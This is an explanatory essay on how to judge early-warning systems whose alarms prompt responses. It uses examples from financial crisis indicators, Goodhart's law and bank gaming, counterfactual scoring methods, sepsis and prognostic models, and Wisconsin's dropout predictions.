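A more serious objection is that officials often respond weakly or not at all. The table shows that a weak response, with k at 0.2, leaves most of the relationship intact. If supervisors cancelled the danger completely in one year in ten, chosen at random, the estimated effect of x would still be about 0.9. Bussière questions whether policymakers act on warnings, which suggests that weak or infrequent responses are common. So anyone who credits good policy for an indicator's near-zero correlation with crises should be able to show that officials responded strongly and often.

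But rare responses do more damage to the record when they come at the highest readings. Suppose supervisors do nothing in nine years out of ten and cancel the danger completely in the year with the highest reading. Fast lending would still predict losses in the other nine years. However, an alarm set to sound only for the most extreme tenth of readings, like Edison's alarm for falling exports, would sound only in the years when supervisors acted, so every alarm would be scored as false.

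A good forecasting record is also not enough to show that officials should respond to an indicator. Woodford noted that the interest rate on Treasury bills, a form of short-term government debt, had helped to predict inflation. But it would be absurd for the Federal Reserve to raise its interest rate whenever the Treasury bill rate was high, because this would push the bill rate up further and lead to another increase. To judge an indicator, officials need to know what moves it and how their own actions affect it, which a forecasting regression does not show.

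### Forecasts and prices that anticipate the response

Officials who cannot observe a danger directly might respond to someone else's forecast of it. Woodford showed how this can go wrong. In his example, a private forecaster observes x, the inflation that will occur if the central bank does nothing, and the bank sees only the forecast.

If the forecaster announces x, the bank will want to cancel the whole amount. But a forecaster who expects the bank to cancel the amount forecast will be most accurate by announcing x/2, since the bank will then cancel half of x and leave the other half. To cancel all of x, the bank should then cancel twice the forecast, but if the forecaster expects that, the most accurate forecast is x/3. For any fixed response there is a forecast that comes true, as in the earlier fixed-point examples, but that forecast gives the bank a reason to change its response, so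 the two sides never settle.

The bank would do better to respond to x itself if it could. But the forecast is always a fixed fraction of x, so the two are perfectly correlated and the bank could not tell from past data which one to follow. Woodford therefore preferred indicators of the causes of inflation to indicators of people's expectations of it. An indicator of a cause will detect it even when everyone expects officials to deal with the problem.

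He found that indicators based on expectations can remain useful after policymakers start responding to them. In one of his models, the central bank cannot observe sudden changes in the demand for money, but they show up in the gap between one-period and two-period interest rates. With his illustrative values, if the bank expands the money supply by 1% for each percentage point of the gap, the gap still moves 86% as much after each change in demand as it did before the bank began responding. If the bank responds four times as strongly, this falls to 60%. An even stronger response adds another danger, that people's expectations of inflation can lead the bank to create the money that causes it.

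Share prices can have the same weakness as the private forecast. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) studied what happens when officials use a firm's share price to decide whether to intervene, while traders set that price partly by guessing what the officials will do.

Suppose a supervisor wants to rescue any bank worth less than 50, and a rescue adds 20 to a bank's value. For simplicity, suppose also that traders know what each bank is worth and that the share price equals that value plus the effect of any rescue they expect. If traders expect a rescue, a bank worth 40 has a price of 60, the same as a healthy bank worth 60. A supervisor who sees only the price cannot tell which bank needs help.

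The supervisor could not solve the problem by doing nothing. If traders expected no rescue at a price of 60, the weak bank's price would fall to 40 and reveal that it needed one. But if the supervisor always stepped in at 40, traders would expect the rescue and the price would return to 60. Bond and colleagues proved that if the supervisor's own information is poor enough, no set of prices and decisions is mutually consistent. They suggest that in practice trading might break down.

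The most troubled banks would still stand out. In this example, a bank worth 20 has a price of 40 even with a rescue, and no healthy bank is priced that low. But banks worth between 30 and 50 have the same prices as healthy banks worth between 50 and 70, so the price doesn't reveal moderate trouble, which is when an early warning would be most useful.

The supervisor can solve the problem with some independent information. An estimate that is always within 10 of a bank's true value is enough to tell a bank worth 40 from one worth 60. Market prices are therefore no substitute for bank inspections. If the supervisor's estimate is only just good enough, it may also rescue banks unnecessarily. Traders who expect the supervisor to rescue some fairly healthy banks push up their prices, which makes those banks harder to tell from weak ones.

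Prices stay informative if intervention hurts shareholders. Suppose the supervisor forces banks worth less than 50 to sell assets cheaply to repay depositors, which lowers each bank's value by 20. Those banks then have prices below 30, while healthy banks have prices of at least 50. So the information in prices depends on what traders expect the supervisor to do, as well as whether they expect any action.

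In the rescue example, the price of 60 correctly forecasts what the weak bank's shareholders will end up with, but not what the bank would be worth without a rescue. As one solution, Bond and colleagues suggest a separate contract that pays out if the supervisor intervenes. If both banks' shares trade at 60 but only one bank's contract is expensive, that bank is the one that needs help. *Taxing Risk and the Optimal Regulation of Financial Institutions* proposes similar "rescue bonds" for large financial firms, with interest payments that would vary with government support for the firm. The aim is to work out how heavily to tax each firm for the risks it imposes on others.

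Prices may also become less informative because traders have less reason to act on what they know. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) models this effect. A trader who learns that a bank is in trouble could bet against its shares, but would make little money if the falling price led the government to rescue the bank.

### Gaming the measure

Unlike the traders in these examples, who are not trying to mislead anyone, banks often have a reason to game a measure by changing the measured quantity without changing the risk. Daníelsson (2001), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, criticised regulators for relying on value-at-risk, which at the usual 99% level is the loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. He argued that banks could easily manipulate it with specially designed trades, because it depends on a single point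 in the range of possible losses.

In an invented example, a bank has a 2% chance each day of losing £10 million. Its 99% value-at-risk, which ignores losses that occur on fewer than one day in a hundred, is therefore £10 million. The bank then switches to trades that have a 0.5% chance each day of losing £100 million. Its average daily loss rises from £200,000 to £500,000, but its value-at-risk falls to zero because the new loss is too rare to count. Regulators who rely on value-at-risk would conclude that the bank had become safer.

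Officials who have set a target may also ignore manipulation by the firms they regulate because they want to show that the target has been met, as Goodhart observes in *Goodhart's law*.

Manheim and Garrabrant classify gaming as "adversarial" Goodhart, which covers cases where someone with different aims from the regulator's causes the relationship to collapse. They have three other categories, which do not require anyone to cheat:

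- Regressional: a measure that someone selected for its good record owed some of that record to chance, as may have happened with sterling M3.
- Extremal: a relationship that held in ordinary conditions fails in unusual ones.
- Causal: the regulator's own action changes the relationship. For example, an engineer might use wind measurements to choose a site for a wind farm, but the windmills would then change the wind.

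Policy that cancels a danger fits best in the causal category. Manheim and Garrabrant say that in one type of causal case, a weaker correlation need not mean a worse result, but they still call all four categories "failure modes". That label can be misleading for warnings, because a supervisor who prevents every bank failure also removes the correlation between warnings and failures.

People can easily mistake other problems for gaming, as happened with risk models. Daníelsson blamed value-at-risk limits for worsening the market turmoil that followed Russia's 1998 financial crisis. Most banks had built their models with data from several calm years, and many used similar models and limits. When prices became more volatile, many banks exceeded their limits at the same time. To comply with the rules, they sold the same risky assets, which made prices fall further.

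Some of the models were also poor to begin with. Daníelsson tested common models on market data from the 1990s and counted how often losses exceeded the predicted limit. For one widely used model, the number ranged from 37% to 218% of what it should have been, depending on the asset and the amount of past data used. Regulators' use of the models cannot explain all of these errors, because a model can be wrong even if nobody acts on it.

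Forecasters can sometimes allow for gaming in advance. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, considered formulas that predict outcomes from data people can manipulate at a known cost. They work out how people would manipulate the data under each possible formula, then choose the formula that predicts best after that manipulation, rather than the one that best fits honest past data. The method requires a good estimate of what manipulation costs, which may be hard to get for a bank with complicated trades.

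Using a measure as a target does not always do harm. For example, a bank that raises its capital just to satisfy a regulator is still better able to absorb losses. In *On the strength of goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi describe attempts to separate cases where improving a measure also serves the real goal from cases where it damages that goal.

### Has the indicator failed or worked?

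Analysts can often narrow the explanation by looking at crises that followed good readings as well as bad ones. In an invented example, an indicator gives a high, or worrying, reading for 100 of 1,000 banks. Forty of those 100 banks fail, along with 18 of the other 900. Supervisors then start using the indicator. The table shows what a later sample of 1,000 banks might look like under four explanations.

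| | Failures after high readings | Failures after low readings | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before supervisors used the indicator | 40 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 58 |
| Supervisors act on high readings | 8 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 26 |
| A new guarantee stops bank runs | 8 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 26 |
| Weak banks disguise their readings | 8 of 20 | 50 of 980 | 58 |
| The original relationship was mostly luck | 8 of 100 | 50 of 900 | 58 |

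In all four later samples, only eight failures follow high readings, and the indicator separates weak banks from strong ones less well than before. Either gaming or successful policy could produce this result, but they affect the number of failures differently. If banks are disguising their readings, hits become misses, so more failures follow low readings and the total does not fall. If supervisors are preventing failures, hits become false alarms, so the total falls and the number after low readings stays the same.

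Analysts cannot tell from the figures alone whether the banks survived because supervision worked or because a guarantee stopped depositors from panicking. They also need a record of what supervisors did after each high reading. If supervisors did nothing and the banks still survived, the guarantee is the better explanation. The high readings are then genuine false alarms, and the indicator needs a new threshold, although the old one could become right again if the government withdrew the guarantee.

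When the total has not fallen, inspections can help distinguish gaming from luck. If banks are disguising their readings, inspectors should find risks that the indicator misses, and perhaps a suspicious number of banks just below the threshold for a high reading. If the original relationship was luck, the banks may be reporting honestly. Analysts can also check for luck by testing the indicator on older or foreign data that nobody used to choose it. Market prices need a different check, which is to compare them with what inspectors believe a bank would be worth without a rescue.

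A fall in the total does not prove that supervisors caused it, because a strong economy might have saved the same 32 banks. Even a complete record of the supervisors' actions may not settle the question. If supervisors always respond to a given reading in the same way, no analyst can separate the effect of the reading, x, from the effect of the response, u. The most useful evidence comes from banks with similar readings that supervisors treated differently for an unrelated reason, such as a delay in passing a law.

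## Estimating what would have happened without a response

To separate averted crises from false alarms, a scorer has to estimate how often a crisis would have followed the alarms if nobody had acted. Counterfactual scoring judges warnings against this estimate instead of against the crises that occurred. The estimate is an average untreated risk across all the alarms, including the ones people acted on. Those are harder to assess because nobody can observe what would have happened without the action.

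Estimating what would have happened without a response differs from estimating what would have happened without the warning, because some people would have acted anyway. Suppose a forecaster warns ten governments, each facing a 60% risk of a crisis, and all ten respond and remove the danger. The warnings were accurate if about six crises would have occurred without any response. But if eight of the governments were already about to act, the warnings averted only about one crisis. Someone choosing which forecaster to believe needs the first figure, while someone deciding whether to keep paying for a warning system needs the second.

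### What a scorer has to assume

The obvious way to estimate the untreated risk is to look at what happened after alarms that nobody acted on. *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models* (Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson, 2023) sets out the conditions under which this works for medical predictions, and the same conditions apply to crises.

Estimating what would have happened without a response requires comparable cases, so for every kind of alarm there must be some that people didn't act on. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) illustrates how a hospital can violate it. A model gives a patient with failing lungs a 9% chance of survival, and the hospital reserves its artificial-lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient does not get one and dies. If the hospital refuses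 every such patient, nobody can learn from its records whether the machines would have saved any of them. A government that responds to every severe alarm creates the opposite gap, because its records contain no severe alarm without a response.

The scorer also needs a record of everything that influenced both the decision to act and the risk of a crisis, a condition Boyer and colleagues call exchangeability. Officials tend to act on the worst alarms, so the ones they ignore are usually milder. A scorer who knows how severe each alarm was can correct for this, but not for a private phone call that persuaded a minister that a particular bank was about to fail. No test on the data can confirm that the record is complete.

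Finally, a response to one alarm must not affect what happens after another. If a government rescues one bank and depositors everywhere calm down, the banks it ignored will look safer than they would have been without the rescue. The error can go the other way when a levee protects one town by sending floodwater to the next. "No action" must also mean the same thing in every case. A bank that quietly raised capital while its supervisor did nothing is not really an untreated case.

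### One hundred alarms

In an invented example, a warning system sounds 100 alarms. Officials act on 60, and 6 crises follow. They ignore the other 40, and 20 crises follow. Under the usual scoring, 26% of the alarms came true. But 20 of the 40 ignored alarms came true, which suggests that the risk without a response was 50%.

Half of the alarms were severe and half were mild. Officials acted on nearly all the severe ones, so the alarms they ignored were not a random sample.

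| | Alarms | Acted on | Ignored | Crises after ignored alarms | Untreated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 50 | 45 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Mild | 50 | 15 | 35 | 16 | 46% |
| All, unadjusted | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| All, adjusted for severity | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 63% |

The adjusted figure is the average of 80% and 46%, because severe and mild alarms were equally common. The unadjusted figure is too low because 35 of the 40 ignored alarms were mild.

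Inverse probability weighting, which two of the medical studies below also use, reaches the same answer by giving each ignored alarm a weight. Officials ignored one severe alarm in ten, so each of the five ignored severe alarms counts as ten, and the four crises that followed them count as 40. Officials ignored 70% of the mild alarms, so each ignored mild alarm counts as about 1.4, and the 16 crises that followed those count as about 23. The total is 63 crises per 100 alarms.

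If the estimate is right, about 63 crises would have occurred without a response. With responses, 26 occurred, so about 37 were averted. These averted crises would then make up about half of the 74 false alarms on the scorecard.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the five severe alarms that officials ignored, four of which ended in crisis. Each case changes the adjusted risk by 10 percentage points, so it would be 53% if three had ended in crisis and 73% if all five had. A standard 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from about 28% to 99%. Even if the figure for mild alarms were exactly right, the overall untreated risk could therefore be anywhere from about 37% to 73%.

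A scorer should also ask why officials ignored those five alarms. Officials may have had reassuring information that nobody wrote down, in which case the untreated risk for the other 45 severe alarms was above 80%. Or their governments may have been too weak to act. That weakness could also have made a crisis more likely, in which case 80% is too high for the other 45. If the true figure for those 45 was 60%, the overall untreated risk falls to 54%.

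A cautious scorer could refuse to assume that the ignored alarms resemble the others. If the scorer assumes only that acting never causes a crisis, the 26 crises that occurred would have occurred anyway. Officials also acted on 54 alarms that passed without a crisis, and they could have averted anywhere from none to 54 crises by doing so. The untreated risk therefore lies between 26% and 80%. (If acting can also cause crises, the lower limit drops to 20%.) The data are consistent with both a critic's claim that the risk is at the bottom of this range and the forecaster's claim that it is at the top.

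The range is 54 points wide because in 54 of the 100 cases, officials responded to the alarm and no crisis followed. Better policy therefore makes the record less informative about the untreated risk. If officials had acted on every alarm and no crisis had followed, that risk could be anything from 0% to 100%.

### Medical models that seem to fail because they work

Hospitals have this problem on a much larger scale than finance ministries and have far more cases to study. Many use prognostic models, which estimate a patient's chance of a bad outcome so that doctors can prevent it. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, argued that the more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. As *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) explains, the developers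 fitted the model to patients whose doctors were not yet using it.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured the effect in simulations that kept a model's predictions fixed and varied only how often doctors responded to its alarms. When the model raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of bad outcomes it appeared to catch was about 40% below the true figure, and the share of its alarms that appeared correct was about 65% below. A hospital that relied on those figures might discard a good model.

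The usual remedy for an ageing model is to refit it to recent data, but Lenert and colleagues warned that this may not help. In their reply, *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims* (2019), Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues explained what can go wrong. Recent data include high-risk patients who did well because doctors treated them. A model refitted to these data may classify similar patients as low-risk, although they are safe only if doctors keep treating them. Sperrin and colleagues therefore wanted models to predict a patient's untreated risk, meaning the risk if doctors do not intervene.

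A prediction model can become less accurate because doctors' response to its predictions helped patients. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, studied a simple setting with two groups of patients whom doctors had previously treated alike. If neither group used to receive a treatment and doctors start giving it to the high-risk group, the treatment helped if the model became worse at telling the groups' outcomes apart and did harm if the model became better at it.

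Van Amsterdam and colleagues' main example is a hospital that used to offer radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. To avoid overtreatment, it now offers radiotherapy only to the patients a model expects to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most. Those patients now die sooner, as the model predicted, so the model looks as accurate as before. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a model whose predicted risks match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it has changed nothing. By the same reasoning, a crisis-warning system whose record stays perfect after governments adopt it has probably not averted many crises.

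Ansari and colleagues proposed a correction that adds the averted outcomes back in:

corrected share of alarms that were right = observed share + (outcomes averted ÷ alarms)

In the earlier example of 1,000 country-periods, crises followed 20 of 170 alarms after governments had averted 60. Adding back the 60 gives 80 out of 170, or 47%, the share of alarms that crises would have followed if no government had responded. The number averted is hard to estimate. For a hospital, Ansari and colleagues multiply the share of patients who receive the treatment by its effect on them, then subtract the same product for the period before the hospital used the model. The result is the effect of the extra treatment that the model prompted.

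This works only if someone can estimate the treatment's effect, which again requires accounting for every reason for giving it, including hidden ones. The effect is easier to estimate in medicine because researchers have already tested many treatments in randomised trials. But nobody has run such a trial of raising a country's bank capital requirements in the year before a crash. The method also assumes that doctors respond to the model's alarms but never treat a patient differently because there was no alarm.

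### Scoring predictions as if nobody had received treatment

Researchers can also score a model directly against estimated untreated outcomes. Boyer and colleagues showed why this matters with a simulation in which about half the patients received a treatment that lowered the outcome. They compared an ordinary model, fitted to everyone, with a model designed to predict what would happen without treatment. The ordinary model had a lower average squared error against the observed outcomes (2.9 versus 5.5), but a much higher one against the outcomes patients would have had without treatment (3.6 versus 1.0). Weighting the untreated patients, as in the 100-alarm example, recovered the correct errors for outcomes without treatment.

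They then used real data on heart disease and statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. They selected 4,149 people from a long-running American study who were not on statins at the start and followed them for up to ten years, during which some began taking the drugs. Again the ordinary model looked slightly better on observed outcomes and slightly worse on estimated untreated outcomes, though the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. It also tended to underestimate people's risk without statins.

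The adjustment was uncertain even though the study included thousands of people and concerned a well-understood disease. Boyer and colleagues estimated the ordinary model's untreated error in three ways: by predicting outcomes, by weighting, and by a combination that is right if either of the other two is. The estimates were 0.086, 0.109 and 0.090. All three should agree on average if their assumptions hold, so at least one of the underlying models was probably wrong.

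Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, dealt with treatments that can begin at any time. Their method stops counting a patient when treatment starts, then gives extra weight to similar patients who are still untreated. They compared it with the simpler practice of keeping only patients who were never treated. In one simulation, the simpler practice made correct predictions look no better than giving every patient the average risk. A scorer who threw out every alarm that had prompted a response would make the same mistake.

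Keogh and van Geloven applied the method to 43,190 people who joined the American waiting list for liver transplants. The average predicted three-year risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list was 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. Estimates from the reweighted records were within about 2% and 6% of these averages, respectively. Without separate predictions with and without a transplant, a patient who received a liver and lived would look like a false alarm.

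When they also deliberately broke the method's assumptions, it gave biased answers, but in one set of simulations it was still less biased than the simpler practice in 58 of 64 comparisons. Few researchers do such checks. Keogh and van Geloven cite a review of 13 studies that predicted outcomes under particular treatments, none of which had checked how accurate those predictions were.

### Sepsis alarms before treatment

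Doctors sometimes respond to a danger before a warning system sounds an alarm, which can make the system look better than it is. For example, doctors often start treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before a patient meets the formal definition. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, examined a widely used sepsis alarm made by Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital records software. Their data covered 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 3,766 with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the definition.

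They measured accuracy as the chance that a patient who developed sepsis had a higher score than one who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Predictions included | Accuracy | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms followed by sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

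Kamran and colleagues concluded that the alarm, whose inputs included antibiotics, was largely detecting the doctors' own suspicions. Part of the decline came from having less information early in a stay, since the performance of a simple model that ignored doctors' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51.

This kind of scoring removes undeserved credit for alarms, but it does not restore credit for averted cases, because the outcome is still whether the patient developed sepsis under the care they received. If an early alarm led a doctor to give antibiotics and the patient never developed sepsis, that alarm is counted as false in all three rows.

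Later results for sepsis alarms have been better. In 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported that the second version of Epic's model had an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.90 at four sites, judged against when doctors recognised sepsis. In the cases it caught, the model's typical lead over the doctors ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, also from 2026, found that excluding predictions made after doctors had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics made little or no difference.

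Measured accuracy also depends on the unit of scoring. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the accuracy of the model's second version was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis, but 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Anyone who scores monthly crisis alarms must also choose between counting months and counting episodes.

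### A cutoff in Wisconsin's schools

Sometimes an arbitrary rule supplies the comparable cases. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that predicted each middle-school student's chance of finishing high school on time, so that schools could help those at risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) says the system's high-risk labels ought to be "self-negating prophecies" and tests whether they were.

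The system labelled a student high-risk if their predicted chance of graduating, plus a margin of about 3 points, was below 78.5%. A student with a predicted chance of 75.4% would therefore usually be labelled high-risk, and one with 75.6% moderate-risk. Two such students differ little except in their label, so if graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label is the likely cause. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that, without the labels, graduation rates would have changed smoothly across the cutoff.

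Among 1,888 students close to the cutoff, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. That would be a large benefit, about equal to the gap between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles for graduation. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have had no effect. At the boundary between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

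If the 4.8-point effect applied to every high-risk student (about 11% of a year group of 65,000), the labels would produce roughly 340 extra graduates a year, with an interval from 140 fewer to 830 more. This extrapolation is risky because the test provides little evidence about students far from the cutoff. The test also compares one label with another rather than with no warning system.

Even so, the test limits how many averted dropouts can be credited to the system. The system's predictions were much too pessimistic. White students with a predicted graduation chance of around 35%, for example, actually graduated at a rate of about 80%. Schools may have averted some dropouts by heeding the warnings, but an effect of 5 points, or even 12, would explain only a small part of that 45-point gap, unless schools helped the lowest-scoring students far more than those near the cutoff.

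About two-thirds of districts regularly logged in to see the scores, but *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the department never systematically collected data on what schools did next. Without those data, nobody can say why the effect was so uncertain or whether schools responded at all. A weak effect could mean that tutoring and counselling did not work or that few students received them.

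### Ignoring some alarms on purpose

If officials toss a coin to decide whether to ignore an alarm, a scorer does not have to guess why they ignored it. The ignored cases, called the holdout group, will resemble the others on average, even in ways nobody recorded.

Perdomo and colleagues describe two trials of this kind in schools. In 2014, the US Department of Education ran one in 73 schools with roughly 38,000 students, and about half of the schools were randomly chosen to receive an early warning system. After a year, slightly fewer students were chronically absent in the schools with the system, but the researchers found no effect on the other outcomes they measured, including suspensions and low grades. A second trial, in 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Randomising whole schools rather than individual students reduces spillover, since a teacher who receives alarms about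 half a class might help the other half too.

These trials withheld the warning but let teachers help any student they were worried about, so the trials measured what would have happened without the warning system. To measure the untreated risk, researchers would have to withhold the help as well.

Ansari and colleagues considered a permanent holdout for hospitals, in which the software would hide its predictions for randomly chosen patients. This would keep its accuracy figures valid, but they pointed out that once doctors rely on the software, hiding its predictions may put patients at risk or deny them a fair share of care.

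Even a small trial can allow many avoidable crises. If the untreated risk is about 63%, as in the 100-alarm example, an official would have to ignore about 90 alarms to measure it to within 10 percentage points either way. If responding would have cut the risk to 10%, about 48 of the resulting crises would have been avoidable.

Some designs require less sacrifice. Officials could limit randomisation to borderline alarms, where they are already unsure whether to act. If they have enough inspectors for only half of the banks on a list, a lottery is at least as fair as most other ways to choose, and it creates a holdout group without reducing the number of inspections. They could also introduce a new measure everywhere but randomise the starting dates. All of these designs need many cases, so they can't be used for national banking crises.

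Randomisation also solves a problem in paying forecasters. In a decision market, forecasters bet on what will happen under each option open to an official, who then uses the forecasts to choose. Bets on the options not chosen can never pay out, since nobody sees what those options would have led to. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that forecasters may have a reason to lie if the official always picks the best-looking option.

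Suppose the market puts the risk of a crisis at 30% if officials respond and 40% if they do not. One forecaster knows that the 30% is right but that the 40% should be 80%. Reporting this honestly would lead officials to respond, and the forecaster would earn nothing, because the correction concerns the option they did not take. The forecaster could instead report the 80% but falsely claim that responding would raise the risk to 85%. Officials would then do nothing, the false claim would never be tested, and the forecaster would be rewarded for the accurate 80% forecast.

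*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) credits Chen and colleagues with the solution of having officials choose partly at random. They might take the better-looking option 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The reward or penalty for a forecast is then divided by the probability that officials would choose that option, so a forecast about a 5% option counts 20 times over when they do choose it. On average, each forecast earns what it would have earned if officials had been certain to take that option. The lie about responding now lowers a forecaster's expected reward, and honest forecasts earn the most on average.

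In this example, officials would withhold a response 5% of the time, raising the risk from 30% to 80% in those cases and adding 2.5 crises per 100 decisions. They could withhold it less often, but then the multiplier would grow. If they did so one time in 1,000, a single bet could pay or cost 1,000 times the normal amount. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities make rewards erratic and expose whoever runs the market to large losses. An official would also have to explain publicly that a country had gone unprotected because of a random number.

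### Five checks for a single event

With many alarms, a scorer can estimate how likely it is that a given one was heeded and right. In the 100-alarm example, 54 alarms had a response and no crisis. If the adjusted estimate is correct, about 37 of those, or 68%, were averted crises. A scorer can't calculate such a figure from a single event. Suppose an analyst warns in January that a bank will fail within a year because of bad property loans. The bank raises new capital in June and is still open in December. Five checks can help decide whether the warning deserves any credit.

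The analyst's claim depends first on whether anybody acted, because nobody averted a crisis if nobody did anything. Here the new capital is on record, but a scorer should still find out who asked for it and when. If the bank had already planned the previous autumn to raise the money, the warning may have been accurate but it did not save the bank. This information is easy to record at the time but hard to reconstruct later, as the Wisconsin case shows.

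Next, the action must have been early and strong enough to matter. The new capital cannot explain why the bank survived if the analyst expected losses of £500 million and the bank raised only £50 million, or if depositors had already stopped worrying by April. A claim that the action averted the crisis is very unlikely to be true if it fails either of these first two checks. Passing both is only weak evidence for the claim, since governments and banks often take strong action against dangers that turn out not to exist.

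Other banks with similar loans that did not raise capital are the closest thing to a holdout group. If several of them failed, the analyst probably saw a real danger. If they all survived, the danger was probably smaller than the warning implied. A scorer should choose the comparison banks before looking at what happened to them, and should remember how much the 100-alarm estimate depended on five cases. Spillover also matters here, because one bank's new capital may have reassured depositors at all the others.

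The bank's accounts may contain traces of the mechanism. If the property loans went bad and losses of £450 million used up most of the new capital, the danger was real and the capital absorbed the losses. If borrowers repaid nearly everything, the bank would have survived without the new capital. This is often the most informative of the five checks, because it can reveal the danger even when the disaster didn't happen, and it doesn't require a second bank for comparison. It works less well when a response removes the danger at its source. If the bank had sold the loans in February, its books would show no losses, and the scorer would have to find out how the loans performed for the buyer.

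The last check is whether the analyst made the warning conditional. "The bank will probably fail unless it raises £400 million by the summer, and will probably survive if it does" commits the analyst to a forecast for each case before anyone knows the outcome. It also specifies how much action a scorer should look for and by what date. But the forecast for the case that didn't happen can still be wrong, so the scorer needs the comparison banks and the loan losses to judge it.

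## What the financial crisis record shows

A recorded false alarm was an averted crisis only if the danger was real, somebody responded, and the response worked. The evidence from finance suggests this sometimes happens, but probably too rarely to explain most false alarms. Governments often do nothing. When they do act, it may be too late, and raising interest rates during a boom may even trigger the crisis.

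### Alarms that nobody heard

Most of the alarms that economists have scored were not issued at the time, because researchers usually apply the method of Kaminsky and colleagues to old records. Goldstein and colleagues, for example, worked out afterwards which months between 1970 and 1995 would have produced alarms. In *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* (2000), they hoped that earlier warnings would make it easier to persuade governments to prevent crises, but no finance minister could have acted on the alarms they scored.

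Ministers could still have reacted to the same fall in exports or foreign reserves, because they had the figures. So some of the false alarms in these studies may have been for crises that governments averted, though not in response to the alarms.

In *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, Berg and Pattillo (1999) tested how useful the method would have been just before the Asian crisis of 1997. They combined the indicators into an estimated probability of a currency crisis within 24 months, using thresholds that an analyst could have calculated before the crisis, and counted any estimate above 25% as an alarm. Each observation in the table is one month in one country, starting in May 1995.

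| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 31 | 52 |
| No alarm | 91 | 286 |

A crisis followed 37% of the alarms and 24% of the months without an alarm. Berg and Pattillo concluded that the forecasts were better than random guesses but not very good. Raising the cutoff for an alarm to 50% left only six alarms. Five of them were right, but the model missed 117 of the 122 months that came before a crisis.

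They saw that policy might explain some of the false alarms, because governments or their creditors might react to a danger in time, especially if it looked like the last crisis. A warning system that worked at first might therefore stop working once it was published, which they called a version of the Lucas critique.

However, averted crises cannot explain the 91 months in which a crisis was coming and the model gave no alarm. Even if all 52 false alarms had come before crises that governments averted, the model would have given an alarm in only 83 of 174 dangerous months, or 48%.

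Bad data may explain some of the misses. Thailand had committed to deliver large amounts of foreign currency later, and South Korea had lent some of its reserves to commercial banks. As *Assessing Financial Vulnerability* points out, the official figures therefore overstated both countries' usable reserves.

The false alarms are harder to interpret because the table counts months instead of episodes. A country whose estimated risk stays above the cutoff for 18 months without a crisis adds 18 false alarms. Three such countries would account for all 52, so a single government that averted a crisis could have produced a third of them.

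Luck could also have produced the apparent false alarms. A 2009 article by the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in financial trouble, explained that nearly all crises combine an underlying weakness with a specific trigger. If a country has the weakness but the trigger never occurs, a warning about it will look like a false alarm even if the government does nothing.

South Korea and Indonesia nearly fit that description. In *The Challenges of Predicting Economic Crises* (2000), Berg and Pattillo applied a later model, which included short-term foreign debt, to the same period. It estimated that both countries were at high and fairly steady risk through most of 1996 and early 1997. Thailand's crisis and the events that followed then pushed them into crisis. If Thailand had avoided its crisis, the same warnings might have counted as false alarms, even with no change in South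 Korean or Indonesian policy.

IMF staff began tracking several warning models in 1999, so from then on somebody could act on the models' alarms. Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo (2005), in *Assessing Early Warning Systems*, found that one model with a long forecasting horizon did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The results for a second long-horizon model were unclear, and two short-horizon models from private firms generally did poorly.

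The clearest success was a long-horizon model. If heeded warnings were the main reason for bad scores, long-horizon models should have scored worst, because they give governments more time to act. This evidence is weak, since the models also differed in other ways, but it does not support the idea that the apparent failures were successful warnings.

### How often governments act

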